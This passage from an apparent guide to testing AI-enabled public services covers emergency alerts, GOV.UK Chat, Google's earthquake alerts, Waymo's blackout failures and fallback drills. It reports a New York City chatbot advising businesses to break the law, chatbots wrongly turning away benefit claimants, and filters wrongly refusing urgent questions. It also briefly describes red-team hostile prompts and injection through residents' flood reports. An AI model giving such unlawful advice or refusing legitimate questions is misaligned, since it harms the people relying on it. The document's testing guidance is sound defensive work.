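Maps and pictures need the same comparison. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) describes a county emergency manager in Alabama who published a chatbot's inaccurate graphic of the winds expected from a hurricane. Most emergency agencies forbid staff to use generative AI, but experts told Bittle that many staff probably use it anyway. Testing the official system doesn't cover alerts that staff write with another one.

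The next check is for missing information. *Content Mapping* (Sutton, Walpole and colleagues) lists five things a warning should contain: who sent it, what the hazard is and what it could do, where it applies, what to do, and when. *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Olson, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) found that only 8.5% of the US phone alerts in its sample contained all five. A model that always included them would therefore improve on much current practice. Software can confirm that each field is present, but a person should check that it is useful, since a word like "soon" fills the time field but is too vague to help.

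Testers should also try the most complex cases. Fadurudeen's assistant had a limit on output length and sometimes failed on the most complex alerts. The flood service might have the same trouble when three rivers flood at once.

### Harmful advice and wrong refusals

New York City's chatbot for small businesses shows that an official system can advise people to break the law. In March 2024, reporters at The Markup, a technology news outlet, asked it whether landlords had to accept tenants on rental assistance. It said no, but according to Quartz, refusing such tenants has been illegal in the city since 2008, with some exceptions. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses* (2026) reports that the chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage and said businesses could refuse cash, contrary to a 2020 city law.

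Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online, arguing that it needed real-world use to improve. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that the site had begun telling visitors not to treat its answers as legal advice. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor, called the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*. The city could have used a closed trial to collect real questions, which do help developers. In January 2026, Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, was planning to end the chatbot.

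Reporters found these faults by asking the chatbot ordinary questions. A test before launch, using common business questions and answers that lawyers had checked against city law, would probably have found them too, although the chatbot might have changed between its launch and the reporters' test.

The opposite fault is a wrong refusal, when a system declines a question it should answer. Testers can look for wrong refusals with pairs of similar questions. If the invented service answered residents' questions, one pair might be "How do I break a window to get out of my flat?" and "How do I break a window to get into an empty house?" A filter that reacts to the words "break a window" would block both, including the question from someone who may be trapped by rising water.

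An eligibility service can also turn people away by giving a wrong answer. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that in tests by the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, one model wrongly said an applicant could not claim a benefit if they received other benefits for the child. Someone who believed this would probably never apply, so the agency might never hear about the mistake. Test sets should therefore include people who qualify for unusual reasons.

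### Clarity, translation and accessibility

A correct and complete message can still confuse people. Sutton (2025), who studies public warnings, testified that many people in one study could not tell whether an "evacuation warning" or an "evacuation order" meant they should leave now. To test clarity, the flood service could show drafts to residents and ask each what they would do and when. Asking whether the message is clear is less useful, because people can misunderstand a message and still be confident that they understood it.

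Sutton, Olson and colleagues (2025), in *The Complete Message is the Best Message*, found that participants understood standardised messages better and believed them more than the messages authorities usually write, even when those were complete. The flood service might therefore do better with a template in which the language model fills only a few gaps, which would also leave less text to test.

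Translation adds errors. Gonella, Menini and Guerini (2026), in *CrisiLangs*, had native speakers translate 1,000 English warnings into Italian, Bulgarian, German and Greek. They also replaced 911 with 112, the European emergency number, because a literal translation would have kept 911. They cite tests in 30 languages that found machine translation of crisis messages was weaker out of English and into languages with little training data. Native speakers should therefore check the flood service's alerts in each language, while software confirms that the times, numbers and place names match the original.

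Translation can also make an alert too long. The warnings averaged 269 characters in English and 331 in Greek, about 23% more. Newer US phone alerts can have up to 360 characters. If the invented region had the same limit, a 320-character English alert would fit, but the Greek version would need about 394 characters and could lose its ending, perhaps the shelter's address.

Accessibility tests check whether people can receive and use the message. Daily Press' *Emergency agencies expand options for getting info to the public* (2026) reports that Michigan's warnings go out by phone, television and weather radio, but that reaching people with disabilities, little English or limited technology often takes extra work. In the invented service, a blind resident's screen reader might skip a shelter map that has no text description, and a deaf resident won't hear a siren. The testers should try the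 real alert with people who have these needs, using those people's own devices.

### Privacy and hostile prompts

Private data can leak from the documents a system uses or from what its users type. Testers can check for the first kind of leak by planting an invented person's details in a test copy of the documents and seeing whether any answer includes them. They can check for the second by sending messages that contain invented passport numbers and then searching the logs for those numbers.

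Both risks arise with GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions using guidance on the British government's website. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the chatbot's developers exclude web pages containing personal information. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) adds that the system warns users not to share personal information and filters out any they share anyway. A warning alone would not be enough. In the public comments under that announcement, one reader included a passport number when asking for help with a visa, though the published page leaves the number blank.

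Hostile prompts are messages written to make a system misbehave, for example by producing offensive text or revealing private data. Before launch, testers often ask a red team, a group that deliberately attacks the system, to try such prompts. GOV.UK Chat's red teams included AISI. Testers also need to list every way that text from outsiders can reach the model. The flood service's drafting model takes no questions from the public, but if it read residents' flood reports, someone could put a hostile prompt in one.

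### From draft to publication

Even a perfect draft has to reach the right people unchanged and on time. For the invented service, testers could put phones just inside and just outside a district's boundary, send an alert through a closed test network, and check which phones receive it. They would compare the text received with the text the forecaster approved, and record how long each step took. They would also practise cancelling an alert.

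A system must not present test messages as real alerts, or real alerts as tests. All ten tsunami cases in an early version of Fadurudeen's dataset were test broadcasts from the National Weather Service. Each had the status "Test", but the assistant didn't check that field, so it could have presented a test to a user as a real alert. Fadurudeen discovered the problem only by reading a response in which the model had identified a message as a test.

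Rehearsals should test human decisions too. Washington's emergency agency says its staff activated the sirens before fully understanding the warning. A rehearsal with a warning for another coast might have exposed this weakness, though that is an inference. In the flood service, testers could give the forecasters a genuine alert for a neighbouring region and see whether anyone forwards it.

### Google's earthquake alerts in Türkiye

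Google's earthquake alert system detects shaking through Android phones and warns people farther away before it reaches them. Its "Take Action" alert sounds a loud alarm even on a silenced phone, while "Be Aware" is a quieter notice of light shaking. On 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-east Türkiye at 04:17, when most people were asleep. The system estimated the magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9. An earthquake of 7.8 releases more than 20,000 times as much energy as one of 4.9.

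According to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*, the system sent only 469 Take Action alerts for the earthquake, and about half a million people got the quieter Be Aware alert. When Google's researchers later changed the algorithm and ran it on the same earthquake, it generated 10 million Take Action alerts and 67 million Be Aware alerts. The Take Action alerts could have given those 10 million people up to 35 seconds to find safety.

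Replaying or simulating a very large earthquake would have exposed the fault. The old algorithm failed on this earthquake, and the changed algorithm did much better on the same event. We can only infer that engineers could have found the fault before 2023, because they would have needed realistic phone data for an earthquake of that size.

The rerun is also weak evidence of how the system will perform in the next large earthquake, since the researchers had already seen the 2023 earthquake when they changed the algorithm. A new earthquake is a fairer test, and *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* reports that the system alerted over 16 million users, with 99% precision, in a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in Türkiye in 2025. But the 2023 earthquake released about 250 times as much energy, so the result doesn't establish how the system would perform in another magnitude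 7.8 earthquake.

Late alerts are a separate problem. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports user feedback in which 85% of people who received an alert felt shaking, but only 36% received the alert before the shaking.

### A false earthquake alert in the United States

ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's warning system, made the opposite mistake on 4 December 2025, when it generated an alert for an earthquake that had not happened, a magnitude 5.9 near Carson City, Nevada. *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) reports that people hundreds of miles away received alerts on their phones with instructions to drop and hold on to something sturdy. A manager of the system told KQED that ShakeAlert had never before delivered an entirely false alert.

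USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) preliminarily attributes the false alert to software that misread signals from five stations as one earthquake. Three stations had faulty communications with the processing centres, one had a broken sensor, and one picked up local noise in a city. The software's safeguards against false signals were not enough to prevent the alert.

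Three of the five stations had the same communications trouble, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. Testers could have exposed this by feeding false signals into several neighbouring stations at once, including stations that share a link. The sources of the original false signals are known, at least provisionally, but the claim that this test would have caught the fault is an inference. The invented flood service should run the same test on gauges that share a radio mast.

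### Building the test set

A test set for public outputs should include ordinary, rare and hostile cases. The ordinary cases should be a random sample of what the system will handle, because otherwise testers can't tell how often it goes wrong in normal use. Testers can draw rare cases from the list of hazards. In the invented service, a shelter might close an hour after the alert, or two villages might have the same name. Hostile cases come from the red team and from attacks on similar systems.

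Testers should report results for ordinary, rare and hostile cases separately, because the overall error rate depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a system makes errors in 1% of ordinary cases, 10% of rare ones and 20% of hostile ones. A test with 800 ordinary, 100 rare and 100 hostile cases would find about 38 errors, or 3.8%. With 200 ordinary, 400 rare and 400 hostile cases, the same system would make about 122 errors, or 12.2%.

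Experts should write the acceptable answers before the test and give each an expiry date, since shelters close and benefit rules change. As with other test data, some cases should stay hidden from the developers. Realistic names will make the model less likely to detect that it is being tested.

### Checking the grader

Reading every draft takes time, so testers often use an automated grader and correct its count. Suppose the invented service's testers generate 500 flood alerts, each from a different forecast, and the grader flags 4 with critical errors. If it catches 80% of such errors and raises no false alarms, the estimated number of bad drafts is

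4 ÷ 0.8 = 5

That is 1% of the 500, and it suggests that one bad draft went unflagged.

The estimate is rough because it rests on four drafts. Even if the grader catches exactly 80% of errors, a 95% interval for the true error rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.5%. The catch rate is also uncertain. If the testers measured it by planting 20 errors and the grader caught 16, its 95% interval runs from 56% to 94%, so the four flagged drafts could represent about four to seven bad ones.

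If the grader also raises false alarms, the formula becomes

error rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose it wrongly flags 0.5% of good drafts. The error rate is then (0.008 − 0.005) ÷ (0.8 − 0.005), or about 0.4%, which means two bad drafts instead of five. A person can check for wrong flags by reading the four flagged drafts. Missed errors are harder to find. If one bad draft remains among the other 496, a person who reads 100 of them at random has only about a 20% chance of seeing it. Planted errors are therefore a more efficient check, provided they are as subtle as the model's own.

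An automated grader can be almost useless. Fadurudeen first used a program that searched responses for certain phrases, then labelled all 342 responses to active alerts by hand. The program had flagged only 4 of the 57 falsely reassuring responses (7%) and 6% of the others, so its flags were almost no help in telling the two apart.

Human raters need checking too. On a first pass, Fadurudeen marked 6 of the normal system's 66 responses as falsely reassuring. After he wrote more precise categories, the number fell to zero, because all six had mentioned the hazard, though some played it down. The new categories may be better, but he wrote them after seeing the first result, had built the system himself, and was the only rater. The flood service should have at least two people label the drafts separately, using definitions they agreed on beforehand.

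Overall agreement between the two reviewers can be misleading when errors are rare. If each flags 5 of the 500 drafts and they choose different ones, they still agree on 490, or 98%. A more useful measure is the share of all flagged drafts that both reviewers flagged.

### The published tests of GOV.UK Chat

Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots that the developers ran before opening the chatbot more widely. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked a version in the government's phone app 2,670 questions over four weeks. The team scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs from the web pilot and reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions from the app. It also watched people use the chatbot, set them timed tasks and asked 15 of them to keep diaries.

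The team used experts and automated graders to judge whether the chatbot stuck to the official guidance, gave relevant, accurate and complete answers, performed consistently, and avoided inappropriate output. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, and the chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. An answer counted as accurate only if it met every standard for published guidance, so many of the failures were incomplete rather than false.

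User opinion changed less. In the app study's survey, which had only 45 responses, 73% of respondents found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. The corresponding figures in a 2023 trial with 157 responses were nearly 70% and just under 65%, according to Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). The surveys had too few responses to show whether greater accuracy made users happier.

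The Government Digital Service opened the chatbot to all users of the app on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and launched it officially on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and the chatbot's performance matched that in the recent pilot. If all 15,000 questions were within its scope, then at the pilot's rates it would have answered about 13,200, and about 1,300 of those answers would have fallen short of the strict standard. The team planned to start testing the chatbot on the government's website later in 2026.

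Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes outside tests by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which found the chatbot less reliable on tax, one of its most popular subjects, than the official overall accuracy figure of 90%. The chatbot correctly answered a question about bank interest, but it also told a user that giving a house to a sister would incur no capital gains tax, when such a gift can create a tax bill. The test was small and doesn't disprove the official figure, but it is a good reason to publish accuracy by subject.

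### Blocking harmful answers without refusing useful ones

GOV.UK Chat has one filter that checks questions before the model answers and another that checks the answers. During the pilots, the Government Digital Service counted 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful response, and the filters stopped all of them. This is encouraging, although the count would leave out any attack that nobody recognised.

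Testers should measure both how often the system stops attacks and how often it blocks ordinary questions, using the same version of the system. If each attempt was one question, attacks made up about 2% of the roughly 26,500 questions in the pilots. A filter that stopped every attack but also blocked 2% of ordinary questions would have wrongly blocked about 520, slightly more than the number of attacks. Testers should repeat both measurements after any change to the system's instructions, because a single sentence can affect the results. Fadurudeen found that one sentence in the normal prompt, which told the model not to invent urgency, explained part of the difference in false alarms.

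The right balance depends on how much harm a refusal could do. Someone with a tax question can usually wait until morning and phone an adviser, but a resident who asks the invented flood service at three in the morning whether to leave home may not be able to wait. In that case, a refusal could be as dangerous as a wrong answer. When the service refuses, it should at least give the emergency number and the current official alert, and testers should check that every refusal includes both.

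Instead of answering in full or refusing, a system can ask a clarifying question or give a partial answer. GOV.UK Chat does the first when a request is ambiguous and the second when the guidance covers only part of it. Both should reduce wrong refusals, but a partial answer can mislead if it leaves out an important condition. When the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group asked about repaying a winter fuel payment, the chatbot began by saying that no repayment was due, though this depended on the person's total income, and mentioned the relevant guidance only later. Graders should also judge the opening sentence on its own, since some readers will stop there.

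Filters also take time. GOV.UK Chat takes 10.7 seconds on average to answer, and users in the tests were more satisfied with faster replies. The developers are considering showing the beginning of an answer while the model writes the rest, but they would have to redesign some of the filters. The flood service has little reason to take that risk with its alerts, because a forecaster already spends 10 minutes on each draft.

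## Testing degraded modes and fallbacks

A storm that causes flooding can also wash away the invented flood service's gauges, cut power to its phone masts and keep its forecasters from getting to work. Planners therefore have to decide in advance how the service will operate with parts missing, and testers have to check that it works that way. The plan also needs a fallback, another way to warn people when the service can't use its AI components at all.

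### Specifying each degraded mode

Planners can find most degraded modes by going through the service part by part and asking what would happen if each one stopped, slowed down or gave wrong results. For each mode they write down how the service detects the problem, who or what makes the switch, what reduced service continues and for how long, whom to notify, and what must happen before normal operation resumes. For the invented service, the list might be:

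| Failure | Detection and switch | Reduced service | Time limit | Notice | Return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost or late data | Fewer than 110 gauges have reported within 30 minutes; the software switches | The three-metre rule, with observers at rivers that have no working gauge | 12 hours | Alerts mention that some gauges are out | At least 115 gauges have reported for an hour |
| Wrong data | A gauge disagrees with its neighbours and the rainfall; a forecaster quarantines it | The model runs without that gauge | 24 hours | The forecasters' screen marks the gauge | The contractor has checked the gauge at the river |
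| Slow or unavailable model | No new forecast arrives for 20 minutes; the software switches | The three-metre rule | 12 hours | The screen shows that the rule is in use | The model has produced four forecasts on time |
| Failed link to the phone network | A test message gets no reply within two minutes; a forecaster switches | Sirens and local radio | 6 hours | Radio announcers say that phone alerts are not working | Three test messages in a row have arrived |
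| Overloaded forecasters | More than 12 drafts are waiting; the software calls in a third forecaster | One alert covers several neighbouring districts | 3 hours | The fire service sees which districts are waiting | The queue has stayed below three drafts for 30 minutes |
| Failed safety filter | A draft gets no result within 30 seconds; the software switches | A fixed template with no generated text | 24 hours | The screen marks the draft as a template | The filter has caught ten planted errors |
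| Several at once | Two modes are active; the head of the forecasting centre decides whether to switch | Forecasters write warnings by hand for whole river valleys | 6 hours | Radio announcers explain that warnings are less precise | At most one mode remains active |

The service switches to a reduced mode below 110 gauges and returns only at 115, so that one unreliable gauge can't flip it back and forth. Reduced service has time limits because it performs worse; in the invented figures, the three-metre rule misses about a quarter of floods. When a limit runs out, someone has to act, for example by asking the neighbouring region's office to take over.

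Wrong results are harder to detect than missing ones because they don't trigger a timeout. UK financial regulators require firms to set an "impact tolerance", the maximum tolerable disruption to a service. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes extending this to correctness, so that firms also decide in advance what level of error counts as a model failure. The flood service could run a few past storms with known outcomes through the live model every day and switch to the rule if the model got too many wrong.

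### When stopping is unsafe

Unlike a circular saw, a flood-warning service isn't safe once it stops, because residents who hear nothing will probably assume that nothing is wrong. The table therefore includes notices to the public as well as to staff.

A stopped car can also be dangerous if an ambulance is behind it. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state that a self-driving car should reach when it can't finish a trip. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith has long argued that the definition needs a minimum standard. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggests that a car that merely pauses in a lane of moving traffic, where a human driver would not, falls short of full self-driving.

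Withdrawing a service before trouble starts also has drawbacks. In ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Smith accepts keeping driverless cars away from some major events for now, but not as a permanent solution, because a janitor still has to get home at night and a hospital technician has to get to work.

### Runtime monitors and simpler controllers

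A system can hand over to something simpler instead of stopping. A runtime monitor is a program that watches a system in operation and triggers this handover when the system seems unreliable. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of response. A recovery guardrail prevents a particular harm, such as a collision, but doesn't do the controller's job. A reversionary guardrail switches to a simpler, trusted controller that can complete the mission. A satellite's safe mode is a recovery guardrail. The satellite turns its solar panels to the Sun and contacts the ground, which protects it but stops its work. For the invented flood service, switching to the three-metre rule would be a reversionary guardrail.

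The service could also leave the model in control and correct it only where necessary, for example by adding an alert whenever the rule would issue one but the model has not. Hobbs and colleagues call this filtering.

Researchers tested a monitor on a small satellite steered by a neural network. The satellite had to keep its sensor within 30 degrees of a target and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. The monitor used the network's internal activity to predict whether the satellite would meet both requirements. On data from the real flight, the prediction began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite went off target at about 1,250 seconds.

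One event can't show how often the monitor would miss a failure or raise a false alarm. The satellite also went off target because it was turning away from the Sun, so a handover at 900 seconds might have removed a controller that was acting correctly.

Testers therefore need to measure both false handovers, which replace a working model with a worse method, and missed handovers, which leave a faulty model in control. The invented service makes a set of forecasts every 15 minutes, or about 35,000 sets a year. If the monitor wrongly intervened once in 1,000 sets, it would cause about 35 false handovers a year. These would do little harm on dry days. But a monitor that reacts to unfamiliar inputs is most likely to intervene in an extreme storm, when the model may still be much better than the rule. Testers should replay the worst storms and count false handovers in them separately.

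To measure missed handovers, testers can plant faults that spoil the forecasts, such as adding half a metre to every gauge reading, and count how often the monitor reacts in time. If the monitor took two hours to react, four hours would remain before the flood. Alerts must go out at least three hours before the flood, so the forecasters would have one hour, enough to confirm only 12 alerts. A more sensitive monitor would react sooner but cause more false handovers.

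### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) told state regulators that 829 of its driverless taxis were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

The cars could handle dark traffic lights by treating them as four-way stops, as human drivers should. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. Sometimes, though, a car asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for an answer. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

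For the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 pm, Waymo began recalling some of them because its facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stayed at intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day in most areas.

Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area, some of which had unrelated causes, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. The county's transportation authority reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times (SFCTA, 2026). It also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is more than the number of cars in the area, so the figure is probably a count of stops.

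The city's emergency services had trouble getting past the cars and reaching the company. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of fire crews at two fires, including the one at the substation where the outage began. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The agency concedes that it can't easily separate the cars' effects from those of the outage, but believes that its records miss many incidents because staff had more urgent work than reporting them.

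Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, disputed that the blackout was unusual. "California loses power all the time," she said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Several experts suspected that the cars had lost their phone connection to the remote assistants, but Waymo blamed the number of requests.

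If that account is right, one car would have passed a test at a single dark traffic light. To expose the problem, testers would have had to simulate hundreds of simultaneous help requests with a realistic number of assistants. Waymo (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in mid-February. One assistant for about 43 cars may be enough when the cars need help at different times, but in a blackout many need it at once.

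Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. This should shorten the queue, but it removes a check Waymo had added for safety. Testers would need to measure both how long the cars wait and how often they now cross when they shouldn't. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company apologised and described better training for hotline staff and a system for prioritising problems, but would not say how long its stopped cars had blocked traffic.

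### Waymo after the blackout

Waymo told the regulators that the blackout raised no issues for new rules to address. The city disagreed and asked the regulators to require companies to make emergency plans and test them with public agencies, both in discussion exercises and on the road.

New California rules set some measurable criteria. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that companies must be able to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and must direct their cars out of a restricted emergency area within two minutes of an order. A useful test would place 31 calls during a simulated blackout, since answering one call under normal conditions is little evidence that a company can meet the limit in an emergency.

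The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Three days later, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). The mayor wrote to the state that the manual overrides meant for public safety staff reportedly "did not work as designed". He asked for proof that the fleets can handle large incidents.

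In November, Waymo acted earlier. It tracked an approaching storm and reduced its fleet, then paused service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Reducing the fleet in advance limits how many cars can get stuck, but it doesn't help the ones still on the road.

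### Forty alerts and two forecasters

The invented flood service has the same weakness, as its test plan showed. Its two forecasters together confirm 12 alerts an hour, so 40 simultaneous alerts take them 3 hours 20 minutes of the six-hour warning period. They confirm the last alert 20 minutes after the three-hour limit.

Two forecasters can confirm 36 of the 40 drafts in three hours, so a third needs to confirm only four. That takes her 40 minutes, so she has to start within 2 hours 20 minutes of the first draft. But if fatigue lengthens each check to 15 minutes, two forecasters need five hours for all 40, and the last district gets one hour's warning. The testers should therefore time real forecasters late in a rehearsed night shift instead of assuming that each check takes 10 minutes.

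Poor handling of the queue could make the delay far worse. Suppose the software creates a new draft for each district with every forecast and leaves the old ones in the queue. Forty drafts would arrive every 15 minutes while the forecasters confirmed three, and the queue would never clear. Smith suspects that some self-driving companies manage remote requests badly enough for delays to keep growing in a similar way. The flood service should update each draft in place and put the districts that will flood soonest at the front.

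It could also combine districts, say 40 into 10 groups. If each group's alert took 15 minutes to check, two forecasters would finish in 75 minutes, though some residents would get a less specific warning.

The quickest remedy is to send alerts without confirmation, much as Waymo reduced its cars' requests. But at the invented service's 2% threshold, only 20% of alerts are right. Even if the service skipped confirmation only when the chance of flooding was at least 40%, two in five of those alerts would be false. The region might accept that many false alerts when the alternative is a late warning, but it should decide before a storm whether to do so.

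### Injecting faults

Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose to see how the system responds. For each row of the table, the testers cause the failure in a copy of the service that can't reach the public. They record how long the service takes to detect the failure and switch to the fallback, what the forecasters see, and whether any alerts disappear or go out twice when normal operation resumes.

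Partial failures deserve as much attention as complete ones. Suppose the testers delay every forecast by two hours. A new forecast still arrives every 15 minutes, so the 20-minute limit in the table never triggers, and the forecasters work from old predictions without knowing it. The planners would have to rewrite the rule to check the age of the readings behind each forecast.

The return to normal can also fail. If the model comes back online during a storm, it may draft alerts for districts already warned under the three-metre rule. Residents could then receive two messages with different times and not know which to follow.

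After testing single failures, the testers can combine them. The first six rows of the table make 15 pairs, few enough to test them all. The order can matter, because the service might cope with losing the phone link after the model fails but not before. A thorough test would therefore run each pair in both orders, making 30 sequences.

Safety filters need testing under heavy load, because a filter that works on one message at a time may skip some when many arrive together. AI in Testing Daily's *Where Live AI Apps Break* (2026) describes load tests of SGLang, a program for running language models, with 64 simultaneous users. The server missed 18.38% of safety checks when it used its standard way of clearing memory, but ran for six hours without missing any when it used protected memory.

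If the invented service lost checks at the first rate, about seven of 40 drafts would reach the forecasters unchecked. Nobody would notice if the software treated a missing result as a pass, much as Cloudflare's software turned a missing score into a zero. Blocking those drafts instead would leave about seven districts without an alert. The template in the table avoids both problems. Testers can check this by sending 40 drafts at once and confirming that each gets either a filter result or a template.

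### Failures with a shared cause

The San Francisco power outage knocked out traffic lights, which increased the demand for remote help, and also cut power at Waymo's own facilities. The parts of a service, like separately written programs, can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose the invented service's main radio link and its backup each fail in 1% of storms, and half of each link's failures come from power cuts that disable both. Both links would then fail together in at least 0.5% of storms, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent.

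To find shared causes of failure, planners can list what each part and each fallback needs, such as electricity, a radio mast, a road or an outside company, and look for anything that appears more than once. Outside companies are easy to overlook. Shelby gives the example of a bank that uses one AI provider for several tasks, none of them critical alone, and would lose them all at once if the provider failed. The flood service might use one provider to draft alerts, translate them and answer residents' questions. If the neighbouring region used the same provider, its office might be unable to take over during an outage.

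The testers should then cut off the shared supply. Switching off the building's power is a better test than disconnecting one server because it also shows whether the phones, the door locks and the screen with the emergency instructions still work.

### Drilling the manual fallback

Many fallback plans end with a person taking over from the AI. Shelby argues that a fallback that exists on paper but lacks resources "is not a control". A manual fallback counts only if it has staff who can still do the work without the AI and who practise often enough. In one of Shelby's examples, a bank's chatbot answers customers, with a staffed contact centre as the fallback. If the bank cuts the centre's staff because the chatbot works well, it loses its fallback even though the plan hasn't changed.

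The examples are invented, so they illustrate the argument without proving it. The blackout supports the part about staffing, because demand exceeded what Waymo's remote assistants and hotline could handle. The reported failure of the overrides in July gives weaker support to the part about practice, because its cause is unclear.

The claim is too strong if taken literally, because an understaffed fallback can still do some good. During the blackout, the remote assistants answered many requests, though late. The claim works better as a rule that planners should credit a fallback only with what it has achieved in a drill. If a drill shows that forecasters can warn 15 districts by hand in three hours, planners can count on 15 but not 40.

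Even a well-practised fallback may be too slow. Suppose each forecaster in the invented service needs 20 minutes to write and send a warning without the model. Two forecasters would need 6 hours 40 minutes to warn 40 districts, which is longer than the whole warning period. They could warn eight river valleys in 80 minutes, so the table's last row has them write one warning for each valley.

To make a drill realistic, the organisers use whoever is on shift, including at night, and don't tell them in advance when the model will fail. The organisers should include the fire service and the radio station, and mark every message clearly as an exercise. They measure the time to the first and last warnings, and count the warnings that give the wrong place or time. Staff who have worked with the model for a year may have forgotten how to read the gauges without it, so the region should repeat the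 drill regularly and include new forecasters.

Drills take staff away from other work, and quarterly drills give only four results a year, too few to measure how often the fallback would fail. They are still worth running because a single drill can reveal a problem such as an outdated phone number for the radio station.

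## Checking supportability and releasing in stages

A fallback keeps warnings going when the AI components fail, but somebody still has to find and repair the fault. The invented flood service falls back on a three-metre rule, which misses more floods than the model does, so a slow repair puts residents at risk even if the fallback works as planned.

Before release, the region should check that its staff and suppliers could manage such a repair. Documents are weak evidence of this. A rota may list an engineer whose password has expired, and a support contract may promise help from someone who has never seen the product. Each requirement for the invented service therefore has a test:

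| What the service needs | Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner for every part | Send each owner a question about their part | All reply within a day and accept that the part is theirs |
| Staff at all hours | Call the duty engineer at 3 am on a public holiday, without warning | She is working on the problem within 30 minutes |
| Alarms that point to a cause | Plant five faults and show an engineer only the alarms | She names the faulty part at least four times |
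| Logs that explain past decisions | Pick an alert from the silent run and ask someone who was off duty to reconstruct it | She finds the readings, versions, threshold, draft and forecaster's decision within two hours |
| Written procedures | Have someone who did not write a procedure follow it | She finishes without asking for help |
| Access during an outage | Switch off the office network and ask the engineer to log in | She reaches the controls within 15 minutes |
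| Spare capacity | Send twice the data of the largest recorded storm, with one server off | Every forecast arrives on time |
| Supplier support | Call the supplier's emergency number at night about a planted fault | Someone who knows the product joins within an hour |
| A rehearsed rollback | Return to the previous version during a simulated storm | It takes under 30 minutes and no alert disappears or goes out twice |

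### Timing a new duty engineer

One drill can test several of these requirements together. During a night shift, the organisers plant a fault in an isolated copy of the service, such as a setting that makes the software treat one river's readings as if they were in feet. They give the problem to the newest engineer on the rota, without hints. An experienced colleague might remember where to look, which would hide gaps in the alarms and the written procedures.

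The organisers record when the alarm sounds, when the engineer responds, when she names the right cause and when she reverses the fault. Suppose these happen after 5, 15, 95 and 105 minutes. Diagnosis then takes 80 of the 105 minutes, so clearer alarms or better logs would help far more than a faster rollback. The next drill needs a different fault, because staff will remember this one.

Agent failures are especially hard to diagnose. Huo and colleagues explain that a wrong decision at an agent's seventh step may become visible only at its fiftieth, and that even the best models are only modestly accurate at finding the step that caused a failure. They advise keeping records of every step, indexed by task, date and outcome, for at least as long as the release takes.

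Staff also need to practice tasks they rarely perform. Breck and colleagues warn that if one engineer retrains a model by hand once or twice a year and then leaves, others may struggle to repeat the work, even from careful instructions. Before launch, the region could ask a second engineer to retrain the flood model using only the instructions.

Two well-documented failures show why these tests matter. Both involved conventional automated systems rather than machine learning, but AI-enabled systems depend on the same kinds of installation, alarms and support.

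### Knight Capital in 2012

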